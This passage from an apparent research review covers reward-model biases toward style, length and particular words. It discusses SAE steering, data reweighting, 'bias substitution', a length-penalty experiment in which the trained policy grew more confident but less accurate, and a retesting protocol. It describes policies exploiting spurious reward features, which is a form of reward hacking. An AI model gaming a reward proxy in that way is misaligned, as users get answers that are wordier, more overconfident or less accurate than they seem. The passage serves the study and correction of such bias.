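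A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three kinds, so correcting a model's reliance on style should lower its accuracy on Easy and raise it on Hard. A drop on Easy therefore does not necessarily mean that the correction harmed the model.

The test closest to word preferences added small politeness markers to the rejected responses. This lowered a Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the matching features raised it to 66.0%.

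Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average activation difference between Markdown and plain text, without an SAE. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. Fein and colleagues had more success with a similar direction, perhaps because they removed only as much of it as each response contained, and only at the last layer. Sun and colleagues subtracted the full difference from every response, at several early layers.

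Features found in one model can also harm another. Applying the Skywork features to a reward model called Tulu raised its Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%.

SAEs may be too imprecise to correct small word preferences. Converting activations to SAE features and back changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer, even with no feature removed. That is several times larger than a reward gap of 0.2, although much of the change probably cancels between two nearly identical responses. An SAE may also have no separate feature for "crucial". If it does have one, removing it would stop the reward model from using the word's meaning.

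### Reweighting the training data

Another option is to keep the preference data but change how much each pair counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs. They estimated how giving each pair slightly more weight would change the model's loss on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They used these estimates to calculate weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and retrained the model with those weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, so for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

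This table shows accuracy on all of RM-Bench and on its subset of prompts that touch on safety but that the model should answer.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, before | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| All prompts, after | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Safety prompts to answer, before | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
| Safety prompts to answer, after | 52.2% | 75.4% | 89.1% |

Over all prompts, the 14-point loss on Easy looks like the removal of a shortcut, since Easy accuracy is still slightly above Normal. On the safety prompts, the order has reversed. The new model does much worse when the correct answer is more detailed, so it now penalises detail there.

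Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced the drop on Easy safety prompts to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs teach a reward model to prefer a full answer to an unnecessary refusal. The reweighting treated them largely as examples of length bias and cut their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When they restored the weight of these pairs to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on Hard remained.

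Setting separate targets for each of five topics gained 10.2 points on Hard safety prompts and lost only 1.7 on Easy ones, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The estimates took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The weights also worked on a smaller and a larger model from the same family, but had little effect on a Llama model.

To correct a word preference this way, a developer would replace the three kinds of comparison with matched pairs for the word. The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement. A developer who used matched pairs for both steps would again be testing the repair with the audit it had targeted.

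### Where the pressure goes

A repair can work exactly as intended and still produce a policy with a worse habit. Suppose a policy chooses between three adjectives, and the reward model adds 0.2 for "crucial" and 0.2 for "vital". With a β of 0.05, the formula for the optimal policy gives these rates:

| | Starting model | Trained on the original reward | Trained after removing the bonus for "crucial" |
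|---|---|---|---|
| important | 90% | 14% | 24% |
| crucial | 5% | 43% | 1% |
| vital | 5% | 43% | 74% |

After the repair, the gap for "crucial" is zero and the gap for "vital" is still 0.2. The policy now uses "vital" three times out of four, although matched pairs would show that neither gap had grown.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues study this kind of effect. They distinguish the prompts and responses used to test the reward model (the audit distribution) from what a policy writes after optimisation (the policy-induced distribution). Developers usually measure a repair on the audit distribution, but its consequences appear in the policy-induced distribution.

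Each repair is classified by comparing two optimised policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether true quality changed and whether any untargeted spurious feature changed.

| True quality | No other spurious feature moved | Another spurious feature moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Did not change | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
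| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They add a further category, audit-distribution sensitivity, for repairs whose outcome depends on the data used to build them. For instance, a repair built from human judgements might succeed while one built from a language model's judgements overcorrects.

### What an audit can't distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same audit results can accompany a successful mitigation, a contaminated success, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection. In their example, the reward is the sum of three quantities: a spurious feature that the developer targets, a second spurious feature, and true quality. The repair removes the first. The reward model, the repair and the audit data stay the same, and only the starting model changes.

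For this reward, the effects of the repair have a simple form:

$$\text{change in second feature} = -\frac{\rho_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \text{change in quality} = -\frac{\rho_{13}}{\beta}$$

Here ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the two spurious features in the starting model's responses, and ρ₁₃ is the correlation between the targeted feature and quality. With β set to 1, four starting models give four outcomes:

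| ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Change in second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

An auditor cannot tell these cases apart by auditing the reward model alone, even if they know the true quality of every response, because the audit data are the same in each case.

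In the two middle rows, the second spurious feature becomes less common, which most developers would welcome, but the classification counts changes in either direction. If ρ₁₂ were −0.5, the feature would rise by 0.5 instead, and the proof would still hold.

The proof requires the audit responses to come from a source other than the starting model. If the developer instead samples responses from the starting model and knows β, they can weight each response by exp(r / β), once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. The weighted averages estimate how often each trained policy would use a word. These estimates are poor for rare words, because a word with a rate of 0.1% appears about once in 1,000 responses, and its estimated rate after training then depends on that single response.

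The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, not how often real repairs fail. A second theorem is that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring quality and every other spurious feature in both optimised policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The hard part in practice is measuring true quality and listing every spurious feature.

A repair can also change the scale of the scores, which affects training in the same way as changing β but does not affect benchmark accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size of the scores before and after a repair.

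### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a leading Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and ran each setting four times. These are the averages without a penalty and with the largest one:

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
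|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and measured sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes.

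Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation moved from length to confidence. Dropping a phrase such as "I'm not certain" saves tokens, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, so the loss of accuracy could have another cause, such as the model leaving out reasoning that had helped it find the answer.

The penalty was also severe. In an earlier Skywork model, better and worse responses differed by 4 to 10 points on average, so the penalty for 100 extra tokens could be as large as a real difference in quality. Fein and colleagues had also found that this reward model already underrated long correct answers to maths problems, so there may have been little length bias to remove. The experiment shows that a correction can damage something that an audit of length would not measure, but not how much damage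 a carefully sized correction would do.

### Published corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections on five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve to rewards and lengths across many prompts, then subtracts the curve from the rewards. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

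The correction worked badly under best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt. After it, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter responses on AlpacaEval, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer responses, and the four newer ones did so more strongly than before. With one reward model, the accuracy of the selected maths answers fell by 3.6 points. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

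An overall correlation between length and score combines a between-prompt effect, where prompts with longer responses also have higher scores, and a within-prompt effect, where longer responses to the same prompt score higher. The curve removed the overall correlation without correcting the within-prompt effect. A matched pair always compares responses to the same prompt, so a word audit avoids this mistake.

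The other correction, Fein and colleagues' method of removing a direction, reduced the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate there for four of the five reward models. It also raised the average accuracy of selected maths answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and Lamparth led both studies, so they were testing their own method.

They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, including the two methods they had retested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 found that the resulting policy improved, but did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's quality. None provided enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation, and none measured the policy's confidence after a length correction. The standard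 for certification is demanding, and a correction that doesn't meet it may still have worked.

### From length to single words

The mathematics applies to any feature that a program can measure, including whether a response contains "crucial". The formula for the change in the second feature can also help identify which words to watch. If two words tend to replace each other, their correlation is negative, and removing the bonus for one makes the other more common. Synonyms are the most obvious candidates. If two words tend to appear together, removing the bonus for one makes both rarer.

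Correcting a preference for particular words may be less likely to lower accuracy than correcting a preference for length, because shortening a response can remove facts or reasoning, while replacing "crucial" with "important" usually removes nothing. A word correction that affects emphasis or uncertainty in general could still lower it.

None of these five studies corrected a preference for a single word, trained a policy on the result and counted which other words became more common. The evidence for substitution between words therefore comes only from the mathematics and the experiments on broader features. A developer can test for this substitution directly, because counting words is much easier than measuring confidence or sycophancy.

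### A protocol for retesting

The recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues are to test a repair with at least two starting models and to track features other than the targeted one. For a word, this leads to the following procedure:

1. Correct the preference and record the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt, before and after. If the spread has changed, adjust β or rescale the scores.
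2. Repeat the matched pairs with new prompts and responses. Include synonyms of the word, its opposite and any words that passed an earlier audit, because a repair may have changed their scores too.
3. Sample 16 responses per prompt from the model that the developer plans to train, and 16 from a model of a different family. Use every system prompt planned for training.
4. Select the best of each 16 twice, once with the original reward model and once with the corrected one. Both can score the same responses, so this doesn't require generating any more text.
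5. Count how many selected responses contain each word, short phrase and formatting habit. Compare the two selections with each other and with a random response from each set of 16. Also compare accuracy, length, stated confidence and agreement with users.
6. Build matched pairs for the words that rose, and ask people about those with large reward gaps. Some will have risen because they appear in better responses.

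An 80% chance of detecting a word's rise from 1% to 2% of selected responses requires about 2,300 prompts, or about 8,600 when checking 10,000 words with a Bonferroni correction. These figures treat the two selections as independent samples, but the two reward models will often select the same response, so fewer prompts may be enough.

If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. Lamparth and colleagues use this to distinguish two kinds of overcorrection. If any partial correction gives better results than no correction, the full correction was too strong. Otherwise, the feature was probably useful, and the developer should reconsider whether to correct it.

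Best-of-16 can make a word at most 16 times as common, so it may miss words that are rare at first. The developer can find some of these by doing a short training run with the planned β and then counting words in the same way.

When a synonym rises because it has its own bonus, correcting the whole group works better than correcting one word at a time. In the three-adjective example, removing the bonuses for "crucial" and "vital" returns all three words to their starting rates.
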